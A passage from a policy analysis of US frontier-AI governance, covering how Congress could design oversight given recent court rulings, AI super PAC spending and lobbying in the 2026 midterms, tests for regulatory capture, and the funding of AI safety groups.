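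The committee's access to information would be harder to copy. In 1946 the government owned the reactors, the nuclear material and most of the research, so the AEC could tell Congress almost everything. Private companies own today's frontier models, so an AI agency could tell a joint committee only what those companies had told it. A duty to keep Congress informed would therefore work only if companies had to report to the agency and the agency could demand their records.

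### Keeping control after delegating power

The atomic energy committee would also have less control over an agency today, because neither chamber can cancel an agency's decision by itself. Congress can still require an agency to give notice and wait before acting. The AEC had to submit nuclear cooperation agreements with other countries to the committee and wait 30 days before they took effect. An AI law could require Commerce to do the same before it raised a computing threshold or dropped a testing rule. The delay would give members time to object publicly or pass a bill to block the change, though Trump could veto it.

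Under LawAI's proposal, the president would need permission from Congress before using AI in sensitive government work, such as criminal investigations or domestic intelligence. Each approval would be an ordinary law that described the system, its safeguards and who could operate it. This would give Congress much firmer control, because the president couldn't use a system until Congress acted. This process would be far too slow for commercial models, which companies update every few months, but the delay is reasonable for a system that could help a president investigate political opponents.

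### How judges would read an AI law

Congress will have to write an AI law more carefully than it wrote many older ones. In June 2024, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended judges' 40-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, although they may find the agency's view persuasive.

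This could cause trouble for the FRONTIER Act, which leaves "loss of control" undefined. If Commerce fined a company for failing to report a loss of control, a judge could decide that the model had never been out of control and cancel the fine, even if Commerce's engineers disagreed. *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to delegate such questions expressly to an agency. If the bill told the Under Secretary to define loss of control by regulation, a judge would mainly consider whether the definition was reasonable and within that power. Judges also still tend to defer to agencies on technical facts, such as what a test revealed about a model.

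A second line of cases requires Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency power over a question of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency use a vague passage in an old law to move the country away from coal power. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that an agency would need a new statute before it could require approval for AI models.

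If Congress wants officials to be able to block an AI release, the law should say that they may and describe when, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency section does. An instruction to "protect the public from dangerous AI" would probably not be enough. If a bill only told the FTC to oversee AI under its existing ban on unfair practices, the agency could punish a harmful release but probably could not start licensing models.

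Congress can define an agency's powers clearly without fixing the technical details in law. For example, it could state that the Commerce Department may suspend a model, and let the department adjust the computing threshold as training methods improve. Congress would still have to give the department a standard to follow, such as the risk of mass casualties.

Mark and Scher think the largest obstacle to an approval system may be that ordinary rulemaking is slow. Notice and public comment can take a year or more, and lawsuits can add to that. Congress can let an agency issue temporary rules at once and take comments afterwards. Those rules should expire after a fixed period, or the agency might never hear objections.

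Congress would also need to be careful about how an agency imposes fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own judges to fine people for fraud, because defendants had a right to a jury. The ruling may not cover every kind of regulatory fine, but Congress could avoid the dispute by having federal courts impose large AI fines.

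### A regulator the president can dismiss

*Trump v. Slaughter*, the ruling that weakened the FTC's independence, limits what Congress can achieve by creating a commission. Even if Congress gave commissioners fixed terms and reserved seats for both parties, a president could still dismiss them over a decision about a favoured company. The Court suggested in 2025 that the Federal Reserve was a special case, but an AI regulator would look much more like the FTC.

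Congress can still make political interference harder to hide. A law could require the regulator to publish the reasons for its decisions and to send evaluators' findings to Congress and the White House at the same time. It could also let a court enforce deadlines. Senate confirmation, which Trahan's revised bill requires for the head of the new office, would give senators some influence over the choice but none over a later dismissal.

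GAO is another partial answer. Only Congress can remove its head before the end of a 15-year term, so GAO could check the regulator's work without fear of the president. But it could not run the system itself, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, which would include ordering a company to stop a model. Congress therefore probably cannot give one body both independence from the president and the power to give orders.

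State attorneys general provide some further protection, because the president cannot dismiss them. That is a good reason for a federal law to let them enforce its reporting rules, as the FRONTIER Act would.

### Free speech and rules for developers

The First Amendment limits what the government can force companies to say, as well as what it can stop them from saying. Courts usually uphold requirements to disclose ordinary facts, such as product warnings, but are more likely to strike down requirements to give opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of two California laws. One required social media companies to report how they handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation, and the other required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material.

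AI companies could use these rulings against a duty to publish a safety framework, since judging whether a model is dangerous involves opinion. States and Congress could reply that the risk of a model helping to build a biological weapon is very different from a political argument about hate speech. That seems right, but the legally safest disclosure rules would ask for facts, such as which tests the developer ran, the results and what happened in an incident. Keeping the reports confidential might not solve the problem, because the assessments under the children's law were not meant for publication either.

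Licensing raises the separate question of whether a model is speech. Mark and Scher, who support approval rules, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. The law is unsettled. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued over a rule that required a licence to export his encryption software. A district court agreed that the software's source code was speech, but the case left no binding precedent.

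Even if courts did protect models as speech, Mark and Scher expect approval rules to survive if they include proper safeguards. In film censorship cases, the Supreme Court required officials to decide quickly, justify any ban and allow prompt judicial review. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional orders look vulnerable by that standard, which is another reason to guarantee developers an early court hearing.

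Restricting research would be much harder. Mark and Scher expect courts to find a ban on publishing AI research unconstitutional unless the government could prove a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. That would be a serious problem for proposals such as MIRI's draft treaty, which would control some research into more efficient training.

Nobody can be sure how the courts will rule, so drafters should keep the reporting, auditing and emergency sections independent of one another. A clause stating that each section survives if a court strikes down another would also help. Without that separation, a successful challenge to the public safety frameworks could also invalidate the duty to report incidents.

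## Industry money in the 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent about $79 million trying to influence elections for 68 House and Senate seats in the next Congress. This total comes from a tracker run by the independent researcher Molly White and is cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light rules and a single national standard, while Public First wants stronger safeguards.

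### How a single-issue super PAC works

Leading the Future took its methods from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. Fairshake first built a large reserve, which needed only a few donors because a super PAC can take unlimited sums from companies. The crypto industry raised more than $197 million for the 2024 elections and spent at least $133 million, according to The Intercept (2024).

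The network used much of this money against a few opponents. According to Protos' *How much Fairshake and its affiliates spent in your state*, it spent about $10 million opposing Katie Porter, a Democrat who ran unsuccessfully for the Senate in California. It also spent over $40 million in Ohio to help Bernie Moreno defeat Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee.

The Ohio ads promised manufacturing jobs and tougher action on immigration. According to White in *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, voters there never saw ads about crypto policy. An industry can therefore help remove a critic without persuading voters to agree with it.

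Fairshake also supported allies in both parties, which gave the industry support in Congress whichever party controlled it. It had one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats. It spent about $10 million each on two Democratic Senate candidates, Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, who both won.

Deterrence is the cheapest part of the method. Suppose a senator thinks that sponsoring a strict bill would raise the chance of a Fairshake-style attack from 1% to 10%, and that an attack would cut the senator's chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. Sponsoring the bill would lower that chance by 1.8 points on average. A committed reformer would probably accept that, but a senator with only a mild interest might leave the bill to someone else. If fifty members reason this way, a super PAC can influence all of them by attacking one or two.

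The threat works only if politicians know about it, so Fairshake took credit for Brown's defeat almost immediately. It announced, "Thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with some of the same people as Fairshake. Josh Vlasto, a longtime Fairshake adviser, helps to lead it. White also names Chris Lehane, now OpenAI's policy chief, as a figure behind both networks.

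| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light rules and one national standard | Stronger safeguards, with state laws kept unless federal law is comprehensive |
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic ($20 million, with conditions), Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Total raised, by its own account | Over $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
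| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |

Smaller donors to Leading the Future include the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity. The network's total, from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), includes affiliated groups, so it is much larger than the sums in the main super PAC's own filings. In its Federal Election Commission (FEC) report for the first three months of 2026, Leading the Future (2026) reported raising $25.2 million and having $51.1 million in hand.

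Anthropic gave its $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the rival network. A spokesman told CNBC that the group could use the gift only to educate the public about AI policy (*What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, 2026). But Public First Action also gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter, according to Axios (*Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026).

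Both statements can be true, because Public First Action has other donors. The condition still matters less than it seems. If the group would have spent $20 million on education anyway, Anthropic's gift freed the same amount of other donors' money for elections. Outsiders cannot check whether this happened, because the group does not publish a list of its donors.

The two networks disagree less about policy than their advertising suggests. Leading the Future supports the final version of New York's RAISE Act, which legislators had weakened, and Public First's Brad Carson accepts preemption if Congress passes a comprehensive federal law. White sees the contest largely as one between competitors who each want regulation that favours them. Commercial rivalry probably explains some of the spending, but Anthropic would also have to follow any safety rules that Public First helped to win.

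Meta also funded super PACs in Texas and California, and joined Google in backing another focused on California's legislature.

### The complaint about Delaware companies

In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, an election-law nonprofit, accused Leading the Future's two arms of hiding how they spent their money. Think Big had reported paying 96.8% of its spending, over $6.4 million, to a new company called Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had paid 94.4%, over $4.1 million, to another called Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). By late October more than $30 million had passed through such companies, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future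 AI Super PAC* (2026).

The complaint concerns payments by the super PACs, not secret donations to them. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* argues that the two companies almost certainly passed the money to established advertising firms and other suppliers, which federal law requires the super PACs to name. Those suppliers may not have wanted the public to know they were working against AI regulation, or politicians to know they were working for both parties.

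If the allegation is right, voters still know who paid for the ads but not who made them, which breaches disclosure law but is less serious than hiding a donor. Quick enforcement was never likely, because the FEC needs four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty, and as of May it had lacked that many for more than a year, according to NOTUS.

### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks spent more on Alex Bores than on anyone else. Bores, a member of New York's state assembly and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him because he had pushed for a tougher law than the one New York finally adopted. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

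Bores came second on June 23 to another assembly member, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised much the same AI agenda. He told the companies on election night, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

Leading the Future's target, Bores, lost, but the group did not get a representative who favours lighter rules. It is also unclear whether its spending caused his defeat, since Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. The ads seem mainly to have made Bores better known in a crowded field, according to *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), a report by the public broadcaster NPR, published by WYSU.

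Published totals for the race range from less than $10 million to more than $29 million. The lowest comes from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which recorded the spending before the campaign ended. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a late-October figure for the two main networks alone.

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $9.7 million | Transformer | Four committees, before the final burst of spending |
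| $21.3 million | Sledge | The two networks |
| Over $23 million | WYSU | Groups with links to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| $27 million | Rogelberg | AI super PACs: $19 million for Bores, $8 million against |
| Over $29 million | WYSU | All AI and technology groups |

The totals differ mostly because they cover different groups and dates. Leading the Future's $8.1 million and Public First's $15 million come to about $23 million. A super PAC set up by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen spent another $3.3 million for Bores, and a group called Dream NYC spent at least $0.6 million, which brings the total to $27 million. The $29 million total includes a wider set of technology groups. Sledge's figure is about $2 million lower than WYSU's for what seem to be the same two networks, perhaps because the two counted different committees or filings.

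### The primaries and the general election

Both networks did well in the primaries. By July 9, primaries were over for 26 candidates backed by Leading the Future, and all except Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois had won. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores lost.

Sledge found that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on the Bores race. They then became much more cautious. When Sledge published his analysis five days before the vote, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election as a whole, mostly in safe seats.

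Its largest expense in a competitive race was the $4.8 million it spent backing Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". This race took about 6% of the final $79 million, which seems inconsistent with the 5% figure. Some of the money probably came after Sledge's count, and the ratings he used may not have classed the race as contested.

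Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and most of the Republicans that either network backed in the closest races lost, including Public First's own. The losses are better evidence of a bad year for Republicans than of voters' views on AI safety law, though Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

AI hurt some candidates, mainly because of data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over them with helping Democrats in key races, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. However, people who oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills may have no view on audits of frontier models. Rogelberg cites a survey from earlier in the year in which AI ranked 29th among 39 issues in importance to voters.

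### Why wins and losses are a poor measure

A super PAC can improve its record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. In March, for example, Leading the Future spent $500,000 on Jessica Steinmann, who won a Republican primary in Texas, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Steinmann also had President Trump's endorsement, so her victory is weak evidence that the spending made a difference.

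The totals can be misleading. After the midterms, Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million went to supporting the losing side.

A candidate's defeat can also be a misleading measure of a super PAC's success. Citation Needed's *Elections*, a page of White's tracker, typically counts a super PAC's goal as achieved if a candidate it supported won or one it opposed lost. By that rule, Leading the Future succeeded against Bores, although the winner had sponsored the same law as he had.

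Researchers have tried to separate the effect of money from the strength of the candidates who attract it. In 1994 the economist Steven Levitt compared House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so their personal strengths largely cancelled out. An extra $100,000, roughly $250,000 today, changed the vote by no more than about a third of a percentage point. Levitt studied spending by candidates, but there is little reason to think a super PAC's ads work much better.

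In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on how people voted in general elections. They found effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot rely on party labels. If they are right, the AI networks were sensible to concentrate on primaries, and even a much larger effort in November might have changed few results.

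An interest group can also influence a politician without spending money, by threatening to fund an opponent. The economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan described this in 2013 as the "iceberg theory" of campaign contributions. If the politician gives way, the group keeps its money, so a threat that worked perfectly would not appear in spending records. Leading the Future spent little in November, which could therefore mean either that it had given up or that it no longer needed to attack anyone.

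Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that much of the AI spending was meant to signal to politicians that the industry would punish those who regulated it without its input, or that Public First would reward those who tried. Readers can test this by looking at what politicians did afterwards.

### Whether lawmakers changed course

The crypto industry has a fairly good case that its money worked. In July 2025, eight months after Brown's defeat, Congress passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. The Senate vote was 68 to 30, and the 18 Democrats in favour included Gallego and Slotkin. Republicans needed Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster.

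Even so, Fairshake was only partly responsible. Trump had embraced the industry, and 71 House Democrats had voted for a broader crypto bill in May 2024, months before Brown lost. Some of them may have had Porter's defeat that March in mind, but others simply wanted clearer rules. The threat of crypto spending has also weakened since then. Brown won a Senate seat again in 2026 even though crypto groups spent $64 million to defeat him.

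There is much less evidence that the AI networks frightened anyone. Leading the Future's attack on Bores does not appear to have reduced support for strict AI bills after June. Representative Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July and strengthened it after the election. Slotkin called for a pause in December, although she had accepted help from a crypto network that shares a major funder with Leading the Future.

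The July attack on Hugging Face complicates this comparison because it gave members a new reason to act just after the Bores primary. Without it, the warning might have had more effect. There is also no record of members who considered sponsoring a bill and quietly decided against it. A better test would compare members who expected a difficult primary with similar members in secure seats, and check whether the first group became less willing to sponsor AI bills once the attacks on Bores began.

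In October, Sam Altman told Politico that AI money in politics was clearly not working. ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026) carries a Russian translation of the interview. Altman had an obvious reason to distance OpenAI from an unpopular campaign that its president, Greg Brockman, had helped to fund, so the interview is weaker evidence of disappointment than Brockman's decision not to donate again. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had already told staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction".

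The midterms offer little support, at least for AI, for Representative Massie's charge that technology executives fund the politicians who regulate them. Few candidates won because of the industry's money, and the incoming Congress looks more willing to regulate frontier models than the last one. Leading the Future also has just over $20 million left, far less than it started with, although its donors could replenish its funds before 2028.

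Massie also accuses executives of writing the laws themselves, which would not depend on election results. A company whose preferred Senate candidate loses can still send the winner a draft bill. Anthropic sent a draft bill to Congress this autumn.

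## Lobbying, expert advice and the funding of safety organisations

Companies and campaigners also try to influence AI policy between elections, usually spending much less than they do on elections. Before the 2026 midterms, AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Anthropic spent just over $3.5 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Between April and June, its lobbyists met members of both chambers and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

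### Federal lobbying figures

Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies must report their spending every three months. The figures below come from Axios, including its *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026), and from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The late 2025 column covers October to December, except that Anthropic's figure covers July to September.

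| Company | Late 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $6.5 million | $6.0 million |
| Google | $3.4 million | $3.6 million |
| Microsoft | $2.4 million | $2.7 million |
| Anthropic | $1.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Nvidia | $1.4 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $0.9 million | $1.2 million |

Meta and Google spend the most on lobbying, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending is growing faster. Both AI labs set spending records in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and again in the second. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta still led the large technology companies from July to September, with $5.9 million.

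Sources count lobbying spending differently. Issue One puts second-quarter spending by Google's parent Alphabet at $5.3 million, perhaps because it includes more of the group's filings. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* says OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, up 23% from the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, compared with $4.4 million in the table, so POGO apparently counts more spending too. POGO's growth rate is probably more useful than its total.

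The six companies in the table paid 324 lobbyists between April and June, about three for every five members of Congress. Many work on other subjects, such as privacy and children's safety online. Clients of all kinds paid Washington lobbyists almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

Safety groups also lobby, but none is known to spend close to Meta's total. In 2023 industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI. Many safety organisations are charities, and under federal tax law lobbying cannot be a substantial part of a charity's work. A charity can instead choose a clearer limit based on its spending, up to a maximum of $1 million of lobbying a year. Some safety organisations have set up separate advocacy arms that these limits do not cover, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

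Most of the money spent on AI lobbying opposes regulation, although Anthropic, which wants some binding rules, spends more on lobbying than OpenAI. Supporters of regulation also have money for elections, since Public First had raised $80 million by the end of June. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI therefore overstated the imbalance when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

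The filings list the subjects of lobbying and the chambers and agencies contacted, but not which officials a lobbyist met or what the lobbyist asked for. An executive who spends less than a fifth of their time on lobbying need not register, even if they regularly phone the president. The filings also do not cover advertisements that urge the public to contact Congress, which safety groups use heavily.

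### Meetings, draft text and jobs

Some executives can put their views to the government directly, without a lobbyist. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen sit on a White House advisory council on AI. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, also says the White House stepped in to spare Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from testifying at a Senate hearing planned for July.

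Lobbyists also offer lawmakers ready-made text. According to Issue One, Meta tried to add a clause to the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry complete immunity from claims about child safety and privacy. Anthropic's draft AI bill is a more ordinary example. Congressional offices have few technical experts, so a competent draft saves them weeks of work. The company that wrote it gains an advantage even if the draft is honest, because others then have to argue for changes to its version.

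Former officials and congressional staff are valuable as lobbyists because they know how decisions are made and whom to call. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* describes successful new lobbying firms led by a retired Virginia congressman and by a former Google lawyer who was the company's liaison to Congress.

People also move from companies into government. Collin Burns, for example, left Anthropic to become director of CAISI, a post he held for four days. Banning such moves would be a mistake, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer. It would make more sense to require new officials to sell their shares in AI companies and departing ones to wait before lobbying their old colleagues.

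### Research and technical information

Companies can influence officials indirectly by funding research. They can do this without dictating the conclusions, by supporting researchers whose questions they like while others struggle to get the data and computing power they need.

Companies probably influence policy most through their control of technical information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to experts, who often work for the companies that the policy would affect. The problem is worse with frontier models, because only the developer can see test results, training methods and records of misbehaviour. Even METR, which had desks inside Anthropic, had to leave most of the evidence it found most informative out of its public report.

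Companies do not seem to get this advantage from formal public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information related to AI. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than others of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources.

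This is some evidence against the theory that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. But the study covers public submissions, and a company with a persuasive argument may prefer to make it in a private meeting. The study also measures the evidence that agencies received, not whether it changed their decisions.

### What counts as regulatory capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler described the danger of regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains regulation designed mainly for its own benefit, such as rules that keep out new competitors. Later researchers added the opposite case, in which companies get rules weakened or blocked. People often use the term more broadly, for any rule that a large company likes.

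Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set out a stricter definition in their 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. In their account, capture happens when an industry's own efforts repeatedly direct regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. To show it, a critic has to answer three questions:

1. What was the public interest, stated clearly enough that someone could dispute it?
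2. Did policy move away from that interest and towards the industry's?
3. Did the industry intend this change, and did its actions plausibly cause it?

Suppose a bill gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and Congress extends the deadline to 15 days after a company lobbies for the change. That alone does not prove capture. A critic would also have to show that faster reports would have served the public better, and that Congress would probably have kept the shorter deadline without the lobbying. The FRONTIER Act's deadline in fact moved the other way, from 15 days to 72 hours.

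For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about how companies influenced policy. The experts were congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and four were in Europe.

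| Channel | What it means | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems officials work on | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct participation | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers and think tanks | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for prestigious companies | 7 |
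| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. The majority feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that shut out small companies. Interviewees also proposed 14 different goals for AI regulation, which shows how hard the first of the three questions can be to answer.

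The interviews are useful as a list of things to look for, but they don't measure how well any channel works. The researchers showed interviewees a table of possible channels before asking which were relevant, and this may have raised some of the counts. The interviews also predate the AI super PACs, the second Trump administration and the frontier bills of 2026.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a later study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), found 27 established patterns of corporate capture using news articles published around major international AI events. The researchers' universities compared the companies' methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries (University of Edinburgh, *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*). News coverage is a good source for finding tactics that companies use openly. It is much less useful for showing whether those tactics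 changed an official's decision, because journalists rarely know what the official would have done without the pressure.

Groups other than AI companies could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, media companies, healthcare providers and many others, who might use an AI regulator to protect themselves. It also argues that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones to keep out rivals.

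### The lobbying over the June 2026 order

The order on early access to frontier models is a good case for the test because an important term, the length of government access, changed after an argument inside Trump's circle. Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but called off the ceremony by phone a few hours before. He later said that such an order "gets in the way" of leading China. On June 2 he signed a version that cut the access period from 90 days to 30. *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the two versions as otherwise the same in all material respects.

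The lobbying over the draft is only partly documented publicly. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, opposed the longer period. He called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. Some observers believed that Elon Musk had also lobbied against the draft, but there appears to be no published record of what he asked for or whether it had any effect. The administration consulted the developers, and Anthropic called the order "an important step" within hours of its signing, though that comment does not show which period Anthropic had wanted.

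The public had an interest in giving the government and operators of critical infrastructure time to prepare for models that are good at hacking, but also in getting useful tools quickly, including tools for defence. Ninety days is a long delay for companies that update their models every few months. METR's experience suggests that ten business days is too short for thorough testing, but it does not show that 30 days is too short. Reasonable people could therefore prefer 30 days to 90 without considering the industry's profits.

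The order was more favourable to the industry than the May draft, by up to 60 days for each model, but it provided for more oversight than the rules in force in May, since no earlier presidential order had set up a review like this. The draft is a somewhat weak baseline because Trump had never approved it.

The third question, whether industry pressure caused the change, is the hardest to answer. The timing fits that explanation, and Sacks evidently had some influence. But Sacks was a former official as well as an investor, and he may have been arguing from conviction. Trump also had his own long-standing worries about slowing American companies down. To settle this, investigators would need successive drafts, officials' comments on them and testimony about the phone calls.

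Regulatory capture is therefore unproved. People close to the industry very probably helped to shorten the review, but nobody has shown that the change harmed the public or that the companies themselves caused it. Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline, which would be surprising if the industry as a whole controlled the White House. Some companies may still have had much more influence than others.

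### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Companies can also pressure the organisations that criticise them. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies. The subpoenas were part of its litigation with Elon Musk, who had sued in 2024 over its plan to become a more conventional business.

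Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home in August 2025. It demanded his private messages about SB 53, a California frontier AI bill that Encode supported and that was still before the legislature. Calvin saw this as an attempt to intimidate critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said the dispute had made it almost impossible for his group to buy insurance.

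OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of a lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, and several other critics had appeared around the same time. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether Musk was coordinating the campaign. Encode said Musk did not fund it.

OpenAI had a fair reason to ask about Musk's money, but it is much harder to see why it needed messages about a state bill that had little to do with the case. Even Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". A company of OpenAI's size can easily pay the legal costs of such requests, while a nonprofit with a handful of staff may have to choose between paying lawyers and doing its normal work.

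Encode continued to speak out after the subpoenas and has since criticised Anthropic's draft bill as well. The subpoenas may still have discouraged groups from joining a lawsuit or supporting a bill, but as with the super PACs' threats to politicians, there would be little record of anyone who decided to keep quiet.

### Who pays for the safety side

OpenAI's question about money is worth answering, whatever the company's motives, because much of the safety movement depends on a few rich people. The largest funder is probably Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has supported many groups and helped found the Future of Life Institute. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, gave the institute cryptocurrency worth about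 $665 million.

Because these groups rely on so few donors, they may avoid positions that would upset their main funder, and several groups with the same funder can appear to be independent of one another. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, so some of the funding for groups that warn about AI came from people who stood to gain if the company succeeded. Moskovitz has reportedly moved his stake into a nonprofit vehicle to reduce the conflict of interest.

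Supporters reply that few other people would pay for this work, since the public benefits from it but has little reason to buy it. They can also point to disagreements among the groups as evidence that donors have not brought them all to one position. The Future of Life Institute wants a ban on superintelligence, while others would settle for audits and incident reports, and some have attacked Anthropic publicly.

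Anthropic's own gifts are a more obvious problem. It gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and announced another $20 million in July, according to *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (Reuters, 2026). *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. The two gifts total about 0.25% of that revenue, but they are equal to half of what Public First said it had raised by the end of June.

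Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, made a similar point more mildly, telling the New York Post that "you get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors" (Earle, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, 2026). Anthropic replies that the risks are real and that it would have to follow the same rules.

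The FRONTIER Act mostly supports Anthropic on this, because its heaviest duties apply only to the largest developers and so would fall on Anthropic before they reached a new competitor. Anthropic's draft bill gives critics better evidence, because it would let evaluators certify themselves and require the government to go to court before blocking a model. These provisions look like an attempt to keep the rules manageable for Anthropic, which is closer to what Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared than to Stigler's original theory.

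### Fellowships and advertisements

Some congressional offices get expert help from people whose salaries are paid by outside organisations. In 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which had received money from Open Philanthropy, was paying fellows to work on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Critics said this gave too much weight to one billionaire funder's worries about catastrophic risks from AI. Horizon said it took no policy positions and that fellows worked for the offices that hosted them.

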